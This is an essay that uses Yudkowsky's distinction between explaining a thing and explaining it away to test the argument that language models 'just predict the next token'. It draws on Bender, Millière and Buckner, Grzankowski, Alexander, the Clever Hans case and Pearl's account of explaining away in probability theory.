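# Yudkowsky's "Explaining vs. Explaining Away" and the claim that language models just predict the next token

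## Yudkowsky's distinction between explaining a thing and explaining it away

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the network in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human ratings, or on problems with checkable answers.

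People who doubt that language models reason or understand often say that a model "just predicts the next token." The word "just" implies that once we know the mechanism, nothing remains for a word like "reasoning" to describe. Whether knowing a mechanism can have that effect is an older question about scientific explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed it in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, a short essay published on 17 March 2008. His examples are rainbows, gnomes and socks, and he doesn't mention language models, so anyone who applies the essay to them has to argue for that step separately.

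### Keats's list

The essay starts from "Lamia", an 1819 poem in which John Keats complains that all charms fly at the touch of "cold philosophy", roughly what we now call science. He writes that it will "Empty the haunted air, and gnomed mine" and "Unweave a rainbow". Yudkowsky objects that the items on this list do not belong together. There are no spirits in the air or gnomes in the mine, but there are still rainbows, even after Newton explained them.

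In Yudkowsky's terms, science explained the rainbow and explained away the haunts and the gnomes. Reductionism here is the view that complex things consist of simpler parts and need nothing beyond those parts to exist, and Yudkowsky thinks its opponents miss the difference between explaining and explaining away. That difference is useful only if the two phrases have meanings that do not depend on how anyone feels about the result.

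### Socks and mirages

Yudkowsky takes that meaning from his earlier essay *Righting a Wrong Question*. For questions that seem impossible to answer, such as "Why do I have free will?", he recommends asking instead, "Why do I think I have free will?" The second question has an answer whether or not free will exists, because the belief is an event in a brain with causes one can trace.

Yudkowsky traces the causes of his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes it because he sees them, and he sees them because his retina sends certain signals to his visual cortex. His retina sends those signals because light of a certain shape falls on it, and the light has that shape because it bounced off the socks. The socks are therefore one of the causes of the belief, and an account that left them out would be wrong. When a traveller in the desert mistakes a mirage for a lake, the causes of the belief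 include hot air, bent light and the traveller's eyes, but no lake.

Science explains a thing when the correct causal account of our belief in it includes the thing itself, and explains it away when the correct account leaves the thing out. This test doesn't depend on how low-level the links in the account are. Both chains run through light, nerve signals and cortex, so "it's all photons and neurons" is as true of the socks as of the lake and doesn't show which of them is there.

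Yudkowsky also doesn't accept "I believe in free will because I have it" as an explanation. He wants the chain from having free will to believing in it broken into smaller steps, in terms that are not themselves confusing. For example, he asks where in the brain the sensor for free will is and how it interacts with what it detects.

A commenter applied this demand to the sock example. The chain jumps from signals in the retina to a belief about socks without explaining how a brain recognises a sock that is rotated, blurred or full of holes. That was a fair complaint in 2008, when software was still bad enough at reading distorted letters that websites could use them to block many automated sign-ups. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter overestimated how mysterious visual recognition is to neuroscience. He may be right, but the better answer is that we can be sure the socks belong in the chain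 long before we can fill in every link, because if you take them off and look down, the belief goes away. Free will allows no such easy check, so the demand for detail is stronger there.

### What "mere" adds

Next comes what Yudkowsky calls the classic objection to reductionism. If reductionism is correct, then your belief in it is itself the mere result of molecules in motion, so why should anyone listen to you? (He insisted in the comments that he had not invented this opponent. A web search for objections to materialism had turned up a page with nearly the same argument at the top of its list.)

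Without the word "mere", the premise is that molecules moved and a belief resulted, which any reductionist accepts. That doesn't settle whether the belief is any good. To reach "so why listen?", the objector must also assume that a process of moving molecules cannot be a process of weighing evidence. The word "mere" implies this assumption without stating it, so the objector never has to defend it.

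Yudkowsky replies with an example in which calling something "mere" does not discredit it. His belief that he is wearing socks is a "mere" result of his visual cortex processing nerve impulses from his retina, which received photons from his socks. The belief is therefore a mere result of his wearing socks, which is an excellent reason to hold it.

This answers the objection, but it does not show that belief in reductionism is itself well founded. Showing that would take a history of the belief as careful as the one Yudkowsky gave for the socks. The history of belief in an abstract thesis is bound to be messier, because people pick up such views from evidence but also from teachers and from friends whose good opinion they want, and molecules move in all of these cases. An objector could therefore still ask Yudkowsky to show that his belief resembles the socks case and not the lake case. That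 is a reasonable request, but it can be made of any belief and is no longer an objection to reductionism.

### One world and many maps

To explain why people mistakenly class the rainbow with the gnomes, Yudkowsky draws on *Reductionism*, an essay he had published the day before. Engineers model a Boeing 747 using wings, airflow and lift, and nothing in their computer may represent an individual quark. Physicists who study collisions between gold nuclei use quite different models, but the aeroplane and the nuclei obey the same laws. We use separate models because a quark-by-quark calculation of a 747 would never finish, and all the computers in the world could not hold it. If somebody could run it, it would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic model does, without needing to represent wings explicitly. The facts about wings would be implicit in the model, and someone who studied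 it could work out where the wings were.

Yudkowsky holds that levels exist only in our maps, and that the territory has a single level, that of elementary particle fields and fundamental forces. A physicist who says "there are no fundamental rainbows" means that rainbows are not among the basic things. Anti-reductionists confuse the map with the territory, so they take this to mean "there are no rainbows" and feel that rainbows have been removed from the world.

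Yudkowsky attributes this to the mind projection fallacy, a term he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) writes that people commit the fallacy when they treat the creations of their own imagination as real properties of nature, or their own ignorance as an indeterminacy in nature. His main concern was probability, where statisticians speak of "random" data as if randomness were a property of the data, like mass, when the word describes what the statistician does not know. Yudkowsky's *Mind Projection Fallacy* gives the example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist has treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman alone and forgotten that it also depends on who is looking, and that a creature with a different evolutionary history would probably not be attracted to her.

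The fallacy also accounts for the sense of loss. People removed gnomes from their map of a mine that never had any. But if beliefs feel like the world itself, the mine seems to have contained gnomes until a scientist came through and killed them. Yudkowsky deliberately included this confusion in his own essay when he wrote, a few paragraphs earlier, that the mine had been "de-gnomed". He suggests that a reader who didn't notice the error has shown how ordinary it is.

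In the sequel, *Fake Reductionism*, Yudkowsky offers a second cause that is more charitable to Keats. He guesses, and says that he is guessing, that Keats could not have explained why a rainbow appears only when the Sun is behind you, or why it forms an arc. On this account, Keats had heard that Newton had reduced the rainbow but did not know how, so he lost a mystery and got only a label in return. This may explain the mood in which he and his friends drank "confusion to the memory of Newton" better than any fallacy does.

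### Objections from readers

The essay originally criticized "mysterians". A commenter pointed out that mysterians, in his experience, object to reductionism only when someone applies it to consciousness, and accept the physics of rainbows. Yudkowsky agreed about the word and changed it to "anti-reductionists". The correction narrows the essay's scope. Someone who accepts that optics explains the rainbow but holds that no account of the brain will explain experience has not confused explaining with explaining away. That person is making a claim about one particular case, and the essay contains no argument against it.

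Other readers thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the poem. They said Keats was complaining that explanations spoil wonder, and on that reading gnomes and rainbows belong on the same list, since both lost their charm. One reader suggested a mechanism, verbal overshadowing, in which a good description in words crowds out a person's memory of the experience. They may well be right about Keats, but Yudkowsky's distinction concerns whether a thing exists, not whether it still enchants us.

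In a more troublesome comment, a reader denied that science had explained away the haunts and gnomes. The reader argued that people who spoke of them had perceived something real but given it the wrong name, so science had explained the perception and rejected only the interpretation.

Suppose miners hear knocking in a shaft. If "gnome" means whatever is doing the knocking, then gnomes are creaking timber and settling rock, and science has explained them. If it means a small person who lives underground, science has explained them away. Whether science has explained the rainbow or explained it away also depends on what the word means. Some children think of a rainbow as a coloured arch over a field that they could walk up to and touch. No such arch exists, and two people standing side by side see light from different drops. Optics explains the rainbow as a pattern of light and explains away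 the arch. Similarly, it explains the shimmer in a mirage, which is real, and explains away the water.

Whether something has been explained or explained away depends on how it is described, so people have to agree on the description before they apply the test. Otherwise either side can get the answer it wants by changing what the word means afterwards. This hardly matters for gnomes, since everyone knows roughly what a gnome is supposed to be, but it matters more for "free will", "belief" and "understanding", because people agree less on what those words mean.

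The claim that the world has only one level raises two problems. One commenter observed that the laws of physics are also a map, which leaves Yudkowsky no way to count the levels of the territory itself. The worse problem is that the claim, taken strictly, would undermine his own test. If the correct causal account of a belief includes only particle fields, then socks are as absent from it as the lake is, and physics explains away everything. To avoid this, he has to count the socks as implicitly present, as the wings are in the particle model.

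Yudkowsky words this more carefully in *Reductive Reference*, where he says only that atoms do not seem to be extra causes alongside the quarks that compose them. If so, atoms and socks can still exist as arrangements of smaller things. Many reductionists talk this way. A notebook entry also titled *Reductionism* (2025) rejects the old slogan that there are only atoms and void, because there are obviously also kittens, forests and soccer balls, which consist of atoms and void.

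The distinction doesn't depend on the thesis. Someone who believes that a wing is more than its particles can still agree that socks caused one belief and that no lake caused the other.

### Reduction, elimination and real patterns

Philosophers had been working with much the same contrast for years. In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, Paul and Patricia Churchland take cases from the history of science in which a new theory came to explain what an old one had covered, and arrange them along a spectrum. At one end, the old theory's objects survive under a new description. The temperature of a gas turned out to be the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and light turned out to be electromagnetic waves. At the other end, the old theory's objects turn out not to exist. Chemists once held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, but Lavoisier showed that burning takes up oxygen,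 and nothing in his theory corresponded to phlogiston.

Some cases fall between the rainbow, which science explained, and the gnomes, which it explained away. Newton treated mass as a property that a body has all by itself. In Einstein's special relativity it becomes a relation between the body and a frame of reference, so mass "survives", as the Churchlands put it, only in a significantly modified form. Physics partly explained Newton's mass and partly explained it away, which is hard to record with a test that has only two outcomes. Heat is a similar case. Physicists kept heat but rejected caloric, the fluid that heat was once supposed to be. They also kept the second law of thermodynamics, though Sadi Carnot had worked out a forerunner of it using the caloric theory.

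The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same pair of phrases before Yudkowsky did. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he wrote that people fear Darwin's theory will "not just explain but explain away" minds, purposes and meanings. He thought this fear was mistaken, because a proper reduction would leave all three on firmer foundations. He took more seriously the worry that overeager scientists would skip whole layers of theory in their hurry to reach the lowest one, and end up denying "real levels, real complexities, real phenomena". He called this greedy reductionism. Critics of reductionism often have this mistake in mind, and Yudkowsky says little about it in his essay.

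Yudkowsky, who wrote *Reductionism*, would presumably not use the phrase "real levels", but Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) had already given it some content. One can always transmit a grid of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few stray errors, one can send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these" and use far fewer bits. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

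The wings of a 747 meet this standard easily. A description in terms of wings and airflow is far shorter than a list of quarks, and it still lets us predict how the plane will fly. Engineers choose to use that description, but the fact that it works seems to be a fact about the plane, not something the engineers created. This gives a reductionist a positive reason to count wings among the things that exist, whereas Yudkowsky mostly gives reasons not to be upset that fundamental physics leaves them out.

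This distinction doesn't tell us in advance whether a new case will be explained or explained away. We already knew the answer for every example in the 2008 essay, such as that rainbows exist and gnomes do not. Applying the test requires the correct causal account of a belief, which people in a live dispute usually still lack. The Churchlands remark that, whatever people's intuitions, it is seldom clear beforehand whether a new theory can reconstruct what the old one described. They thought it possible that "beliefs" and "the will" would be discarded, as phlogiston was. Dennett disagreed with Paul Churchland about beliefs and defended what he called a mild realism, on which they are about as real as centres of gravity.

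## What follows from saying that a language model just predicts the next token

The sentence "it just predicts the next token" can mean at least three things. It can describe the task the model was trained on, or the form of its output, which is a list of probabilities over possible tokens. It can also be a claim about how the network computes those probabilities, for example that it looks up which words usually follow which and does nothing that deserves to be called reasoning. People who use the sentence to dismiss a model need the third meaning to be true, but they usually cite facts about training or output.

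### Training, output and internal computation

The penalty in pretraining depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, not on how it computes them. Suppose the training text contains many lines like "27 + 48 = 75". One network might store the answers, and another might add the digits and carry the one. Both predict these sums perfectly, so they get the same penalty on them, but only the second can work out a sum that wasn't in the training text. We can't tell from the training task alone which network we have.

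We also can't tell from the form of the output how the model produced it. A chess master guessing the next move in a recorded game could give a probability for every legal move, and so could someone who knew nothing about chess but had counted which moves are common. To tell them apart, we would have to check how good their probabilities were, especially in unusual positions.

Predicting the next token can't be what distinguishes modern language models from older ones, because both do it. An n-gram model estimates the next word from counts of what followed the previous few words, usually five or fewer. Its task and form of output are the same as a modern model's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reprint a sample from one trained on Jane Austen in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of AI. In the sample, a man speaks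 "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". A current model asked for a sentence in Austen's style writes one that makes sense.

### What Bender and her colleagues meant by a parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mostly about the costs and harms of ever larger models. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It does this using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

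"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The paper infers this claim about internal computation largely from a claim about training. Language pairs forms with meanings, it argues, and the training text contains only the forms. The model's text "can't have been" grounded in these ways, the paper says, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper also cites tests in which researchers removed accidental cues from the questions and found that the models of the time had been relying on those cues.

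Bender and colleagues also explain why the output seems meaningful anyway. Readers automatically form a partial picture of who wrote a text and what that person wanted to convey, even when no such person exists. Bender and her colleagues don't use Yudkowsky's 2008 test, but it applies well here. Their causal account of why we believe the machine understands includes fluent text and human reading habits but no understanding in the machine. If the account is correct, it explains the understanding away, just as science explained away the gnomes. This argument is much better than the bare slogan, but it depends on the claim that nothing in the model tracks the world or the reader.

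Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader of the passage, concedes that much of the training text consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, at least on the surface. He thinks the intent behind it is missing, and compares this to a dog that can go to church but cannot be Catholic. He hesitates most over the passage's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because companies tune their models on human ratings. He is right to hesitate, since ratings record what readers liked, and training on them gives the model information about readers.

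Bender (2026) still holds her earlier view in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, where she compares current chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. She grants that the new systems are more complex but holds that at a fundamental level they are "also only manipulating linguistic form". Where others report reasoning, she suggests that the system models the distribution of word forms and outputs likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning.

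Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence "does not make a system 'intelligent'". On that view, no test score could count as a refutation. They also quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised in 1976 that a researcher who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. This is good advice, but the renamed loop might still convince people. The advice also applies to unflattering names, because calling the loop "PARROT" doesn't show how it works either.

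### The missing premise

Written out in full, the dismissal goes like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token, and its output is a probability for each possible next token.
2. No system that fits this description can reason or understand.
3. Therefore the model does not reason or understand.

Premise 1 is roughly true, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 2. People who use the slogan seldom state premise 2 because the word "just" implies it, as "mere" did for the opponent of reductionism.

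The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). People commit it when they argue that a system can't have some capacity because its workings can also be described in less abstract terms, such as "statistical calculations" or "linear algebra". By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

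Such an argument can work if it includes evidence that a system of the described kind cannot have the capacity. For example, an n-gram model that uses only the last four words cannot reliably make a verb agree with a subject twenty words back, and we can prove this from the description alone. Deflationists have no comparable proof that training on next-token prediction rules out reasoning. Millière and Buckner have therefore found a gap in the argument, though premise 2 might still be true.

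*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two arguments for deflationism, the view that no attribution of mental states to language models is right. Inflationists hold that at least some are. The first argument is that mental states are superfluous, because something else already explains what the model does. The second is that they are excluded, because the model lacks something that any system with mental states must have.

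### Are mental states superfluous?

Suppose a model solves a riddle. Someone with a copy of its internal numbers and enough patience could calculate every probability using multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, without ever having to bring in a belief. If the arithmetic is sufficient to produce the answer, then a belief either contributes nothing or is a second, redundant cause. Philosophers have long had the same worry about neurons and human beliefs. Language models make it more vivid because engineers can write down the complete low-level cause, which nobody can do for a brain.

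Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this argument works only if the deflationary explanation is better than the mentalistic one, which appeals to beliefs or understanding, and if accepting the first requires rejecting the second.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that mechanical and psychological explanations compete. We explain why someone reached for a glass by thirst and also by nerve impulses, and we don't usually feel we have to choose. A deflationist must therefore either accept that neural explanations debunk human beliefs too or say why the explanations compete in machines but not in people. Some philosophers would rather accept that human actions have two sufficient causes than give up the idea that wanting something makes us reach for it. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Jerry Fodor, who thought that if this idea is false, "it's the end of the world".

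Fodor's alarm isn't an argument. Saying that each action has one cause with two descriptions seems simpler than doubling the causes of every action. In Yudkowsky's example, the socks and their atoms both reflected the light, but they were not rival causes. If a belief is a pattern of activity in a network, then the network's arithmetic already includes it, as the quark model of a 747 includes the wings. So a complete low-level account doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, nor does it show that there are any, since there is an equally complete account of a thermostat.

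Deflationists also argue that a model isn't really reasoning because its training text was full of similar problems. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that next-token prediction on broad text includes many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" means doing arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means doing logic. But the Socrates line is so famous that an n-gram model could finish it from counts, so an invented name and category would make the point better. Even then, the example would show that a network could lower its penalty by learning logic, and we would still have to find out whether it did.

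On the second requirement, the deflationist usually appeals to simplicity, arguing that if training and arithmetic already explain the model's behaviour, there is no need to attribute beliefs to it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity matters only when choosing between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and that "it predicts the next token" is a poor explanation because it fits any output.

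In the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use with children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can keep track of what other people believe, it should also pass quite different stories that require the same ability. Saying that the model predicts the next token implies nothing about how it will do on those stories. A deflationist might predict that it will fail when someone rewords the story, but that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token prediction is compatible with both hypotheses.

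This needs correcting, because the arithmetic does predict every output exactly once the actual numbers are filled in. Doing the arithmetic is the same as running the model. Only the remark "it's only arithmetic" predicts nothing. The correction helps their case, since anyone who rejects the explanation "it keeps track of beliefs" has to say which specific computation the model does instead.

### Are mental states excluded?

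A deflationist can accept all of this and still argue that some things require the right history. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one and still not be money, because of where it came from. Grzankowski and colleagues recall Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls through sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so the line does not in itself depict him.

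If understanding is like money or depiction, premise 2 could be true regardless of how well a model performs or what goes on inside it. Grzankowski and colleagues read the parrot paper this way. A system can come to produce coherent text by being trained to predict the next word well, or by living among speakers and having to work out their intentions. On this reading, only the second history produces understanding. Other deflationists appeal to the body, and might say, for example, that only an embodied creature can feel pain and that a language model has no body.

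Grzankowski and colleagues give two replies. First, they question whether models lack the required history. A network that learns to predict what people write may learn to represent what those people intend, and fine-tuning on human ratings rewards it for anticipating what people prefer. They call this plausible, and a stronger claim would need evidence about what the networks represent. Second, they argue that cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about what a mental state requires. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether consciousness needs a body. The deflationist therefore has to defend the requirement, though it could still turn out to be correct.

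Putnam's ant example is persuasive partly because the likeness was an accident. If ants drew a recognisable portrait of anyone you named, we would want to know how they did it, and "it's just a line in the sand" would not satisfy anybody. The argument from history is therefore stronger against the claim that a model means something by its words than against the claim that it can work out the answer. Similarly, the claim that pain requires a body has no bearing on whether a model can do algebra.

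### Justaism and fine-tuning

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticize the slogan itself in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They use computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Justaism" for calling models "just" something simple without saying which capacity they lack. They exempt substantive arguments, including those in Bender's earlier work on form and meaning.

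One version of Justaism is "it's just a next-token predictor". Hussain and colleagues reply that humans would then be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. The joke is a counterexample to the assumption that a simple objective can only produce a simple system. They admit that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than any collection of online text. The counterexample still holds, but it doesn't show whether next-token prediction in particular produces reasoning.

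The other version is "it's just a machine". Hussain and colleagues think that defining cognition as human, which would rule machines out, is too restrictive to be useful. Biologists learned a good deal once they allowed themselves to ask whether animals have emotions or self-awareness. Hussain and colleagues agree that people attribute thought too readily to simple programs, but they add that people have also long thought their own minds more special than they are.

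The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that the slogan is out of date. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), she gives the prompt "who was the president in 1880" to GPT-2, an old model that had only been through pretraining, and it continues with an invented story about a president who resigned. Current chatbots answer the question because developers have fine-tuned them. Piper concludes that these chatbots are not simply next-token predictors.

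A reader replied to Piper that models at every stage are next-token predictors, and that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities. Piper is right about training, but the reader is right that a fine-tuned model still outputs a probability for each possible next token. "Predict" has become a slightly odd word for this, since the probabilities no longer estimate how some existing text continues. Neither of them has shown what the network computes.

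Piper also claims that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pretraining. Her comparison of GPT-2 with a modern chatbot can't support this, because it mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of size. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as she acknowledges. Hussain and colleagues noted in 2025 that the vast majority of data and computing power still went into pretraining.

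### Alexander's levels of optimization

Scott Alexander took up the exchange between Piper and her readers in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the slogan confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, the genome gave us ways of learning, and learning shaped the circuits we use for algebra. Someone solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, companies chose next-token prediction as a way for models to learn, and that learning shaped whatever circuits a model uses for algebra. Those circuits need not contain anything like the question "what is the next token?"

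Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution is the outer process in humans while next-token prediction is the inner one in AI. To fix this, he relies on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. This lets him say that people are next-token predictors too, or more precisely next-sense-datum predictors. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists dispute how much of the brain it explains. If it is wrong, Alexander loses the close match between brains and models, but his point about confusing an objective with the thing it produced still stands. He also writes that the inside of a model probably looks like a world-model, as ours does. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the point about levels.

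Bender rejects such comparisons. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she endorses the criticism that likening brains to computers underestimates the mind's complexity and overestimates the computer's wisdom. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that people are stochastic parrots, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did in a 2022 tweet. It doesn't apply to Hussain and colleagues, who call people "next-child producers" only to show that the reasoning is bad.

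### Yudkowsky's later answer

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky answers the slogan by looking at how hard the task is, rather than by using his own distinction between explaining and explaining away. He argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a system trained on human text may need more intelligence than the people who wrote it. Someone who wants to write "8633 = 89 × 97" can pick the two primes and multiply them. A predictor that has read only "8633 =" has to find the factors. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, though multiplying them remains easy.

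The page by Yudkowsky and Soares gives a more ordinary example, a medical report which states that on the third day in hospital a patient became confused and developed tremors, and that blood ammonia levels "were found to be". The doctor who wrote the next word had the laboratory result, but the model has to guess the word from the rest of the report. In the example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent, "normal" 20 per cent and all other words 10 per cent, and the actual word is "normal".

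The penalty for this token is therefore −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", the penalty would have been −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Training changes the network's internal numbers slightly so that "normal" would have scored higher. It pushes each word's score up or down in proportion to the error in that word's probability. The score for "normal" is pushed up in proportion to 0.8, because its probability was 0.2 and should have been 1. "Elevated" had a probability of 0.7 that should have been 0, so its score is pushed down in proportion to 0.7. The other words' scores are also pushed down in proportion to their probabilities, which total 0.1.

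The model learns very little from one such correction, and its guess may even have been the best one possible given what it had read. But over many reports, a model can lower its average penalty by using clues about the patient. For example, severe alcohol withdrawal often sets in after two or three days without a drink and causes confusion and tremors without necessarily raising ammonia. If an earlier line mentions heavy drinking and healthy liver tests, and a model uses it to give "normal" a probability of 80 per cent, its penalty is only −ln 0.8 = 0.22. To make such gains across many kinds of cases, it has to learn a lot about how illnesses work.

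This removes one reason for believing premise 2, the idea that predicting words must be a shallow task. It doesn't show how much medicine any given model has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a very small model might only learn to write medical-sounding gibberish, though it would have had the same training objective as a large one. They also rely on the claim that large models do well on benchmarks comparing them with doctors, which needs evidence from tests.

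### What the comparison with people can't show

Many of these replies point out that the dismissal would rule out human minds too. If "only arithmetic" rules out beliefs in a model, "only neurons" rules them out in us. Since we do have beliefs, something is wrong with the reasoning. This refutes the dismissal, but it gives no support to the claim that models have beliefs. The same reply could be used to defend the mind of a pocket calculator, since "only arithmetic" is no better an argument there.

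We believe in human minds because we each have our own case to go on, and other people are built and behave like us. An inflationist also needs a positive reason to believe that language models have minds, beyond the failure of arguments against it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to models counts as evidence unless something defeats it. This evidence is weak on its own, because people also readily attributed understanding to ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case for cognition in language models.

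## When an explanation does discredit the thing explained

Sometimes learning how something works is a good reason to stop believing in it, so some deflationary arguments that appeal to a mechanism are good ones. One of the clearest examples involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. Von Osten charged no admission, and in 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery. Hans also answered correctly for other people, which made it seem unlikely that his owner was signalling to him.

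In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans had to read a number from a card, he tapped correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials if nobody had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem after they both knew the answer, he got 29 out of 31.

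Von Osten believed that the horse's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst found that Hans did just as well without any question, spoken or silent. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got only 2 of 35 trials right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, compared with 89 per cent of 56 trials when he could. Pfungst counted trials separately when he was unsure whether Hans could see. With smaller blinders, Hans succeeded in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials, and anyone who had counted them as blind would have concluded that he didn't need to see.

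Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans was watching people's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

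By Yudkowsky's test, this explained away the horse's arithmetic. The correct account of why spectators believed in it does include adding 3 and 4, but the questioner did the adding. Hans did have a remarkable ability to notice movements so slight that people who didn't know what to look for missed them, however closely they watched.

Pfungst discredited Hans's arithmetic by identifying a particular cause of his answers, predicting that he would fail when it was absent, and using it to produce wrong answers whenever he liked. Saying "It's only nerves and muscles" would not have discredited the arithmetic, because that would be equally true of a horse that could add.

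"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," by Bender and her colleagues, gives a similar account of language models, in which the reader supplies the meaning as the questioner supplied the sum. This may explain why fluent text seems meaningful, but it can't explain why a program written by a model runs correctly, since a computer can check that without a reader. The model might, however, have copied the program from its training text. In most disputes about what models can do, the possibility of copying is the closest parallel to the questioner's head movements.

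### Explaining away in probability theory

Computer scientists and statisticians also use the phrase "explaining away", but they mean something different from Yudkowsky. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe it as a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to suppose another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1987) gives the example of wet grass. If you find the grass wet, you suspect that it rained, but you suspect rain less if you then learn that a sprinkler was on.

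If rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, learning about one should change our belief about the other only when we know the grass is wet. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) shows that the same is true of any two independent causes of a shared effect.

Yudkowsky asks a yes-or-no question, whether a thing is among the actual causes of our belief in it, while Pearl asks how much we should believe in one possible cause after learning about another. Learning that the sprinkler was on weakens the wet grass as evidence of rain, but doesn't show that the night was dry. Yudkowsky's test has a similar limit, since a traveller who learns that he has seen a mirage has lost his reason to expect a lake, but there might still be one behind the next dune.

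In another of Pearl's examples, a boy called Joe can recite Shakespeare, which suggests that he can read. Then we learn that Joe is blind and always repeats what he hears. Since he repeats what he hears, his recital is no longer evidence that he can read, though he might still be able to. His blindness is evidence that he can't, at least from ordinary print. People who call a language model a parrot often conclude that it lacks some ability, which would require evidence like Joe's blindness, when they only have evidence like his repeating.

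### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows when a discovery should lower our confidence. Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a capacity C, such as the ability to solve a certain type of logic puzzle, and a 50 per cent chance that the questions on a test for C leaked into its training text, independently of whether it has C. The model is certain to pass if it has C or has seen the questions. Otherwise it has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck.

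The model passes. A model with C always passes, and a model without C passes 55 per cent of the time, because of a leak or luck. The probability that this model has C is now 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55) = 0.44. Then we learn that the questions leaked. Every model passes a leaked test, so passing is no longer evidence of C and the probability returns to 0.30. If we had learned that there was no leak, it would have risen to 0.81.

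Suppose that researchers look inside the model for a mechanism instead of checking for a leak. They would find the mechanism in 90 per cent of systems that have C and in 10 per cent of those that don't. A system with the mechanism always passes the test, and a system without it has a 10 per cent chance of passing. Passing raises the probability of C from 0.30 to 0.67, and finding the mechanism then raises it to 0.79.

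| What we learn | How often this happens in systems with C | How often in systems without C | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (a leak is possible) | 100% | 55% | 0.44 |
| Passed, and the test leaked | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Passed, and the test did not leak | 50% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Passed (a mechanism is possible) | 91% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Passed, and the mechanism is there | 90% | 10% | 0.79 |
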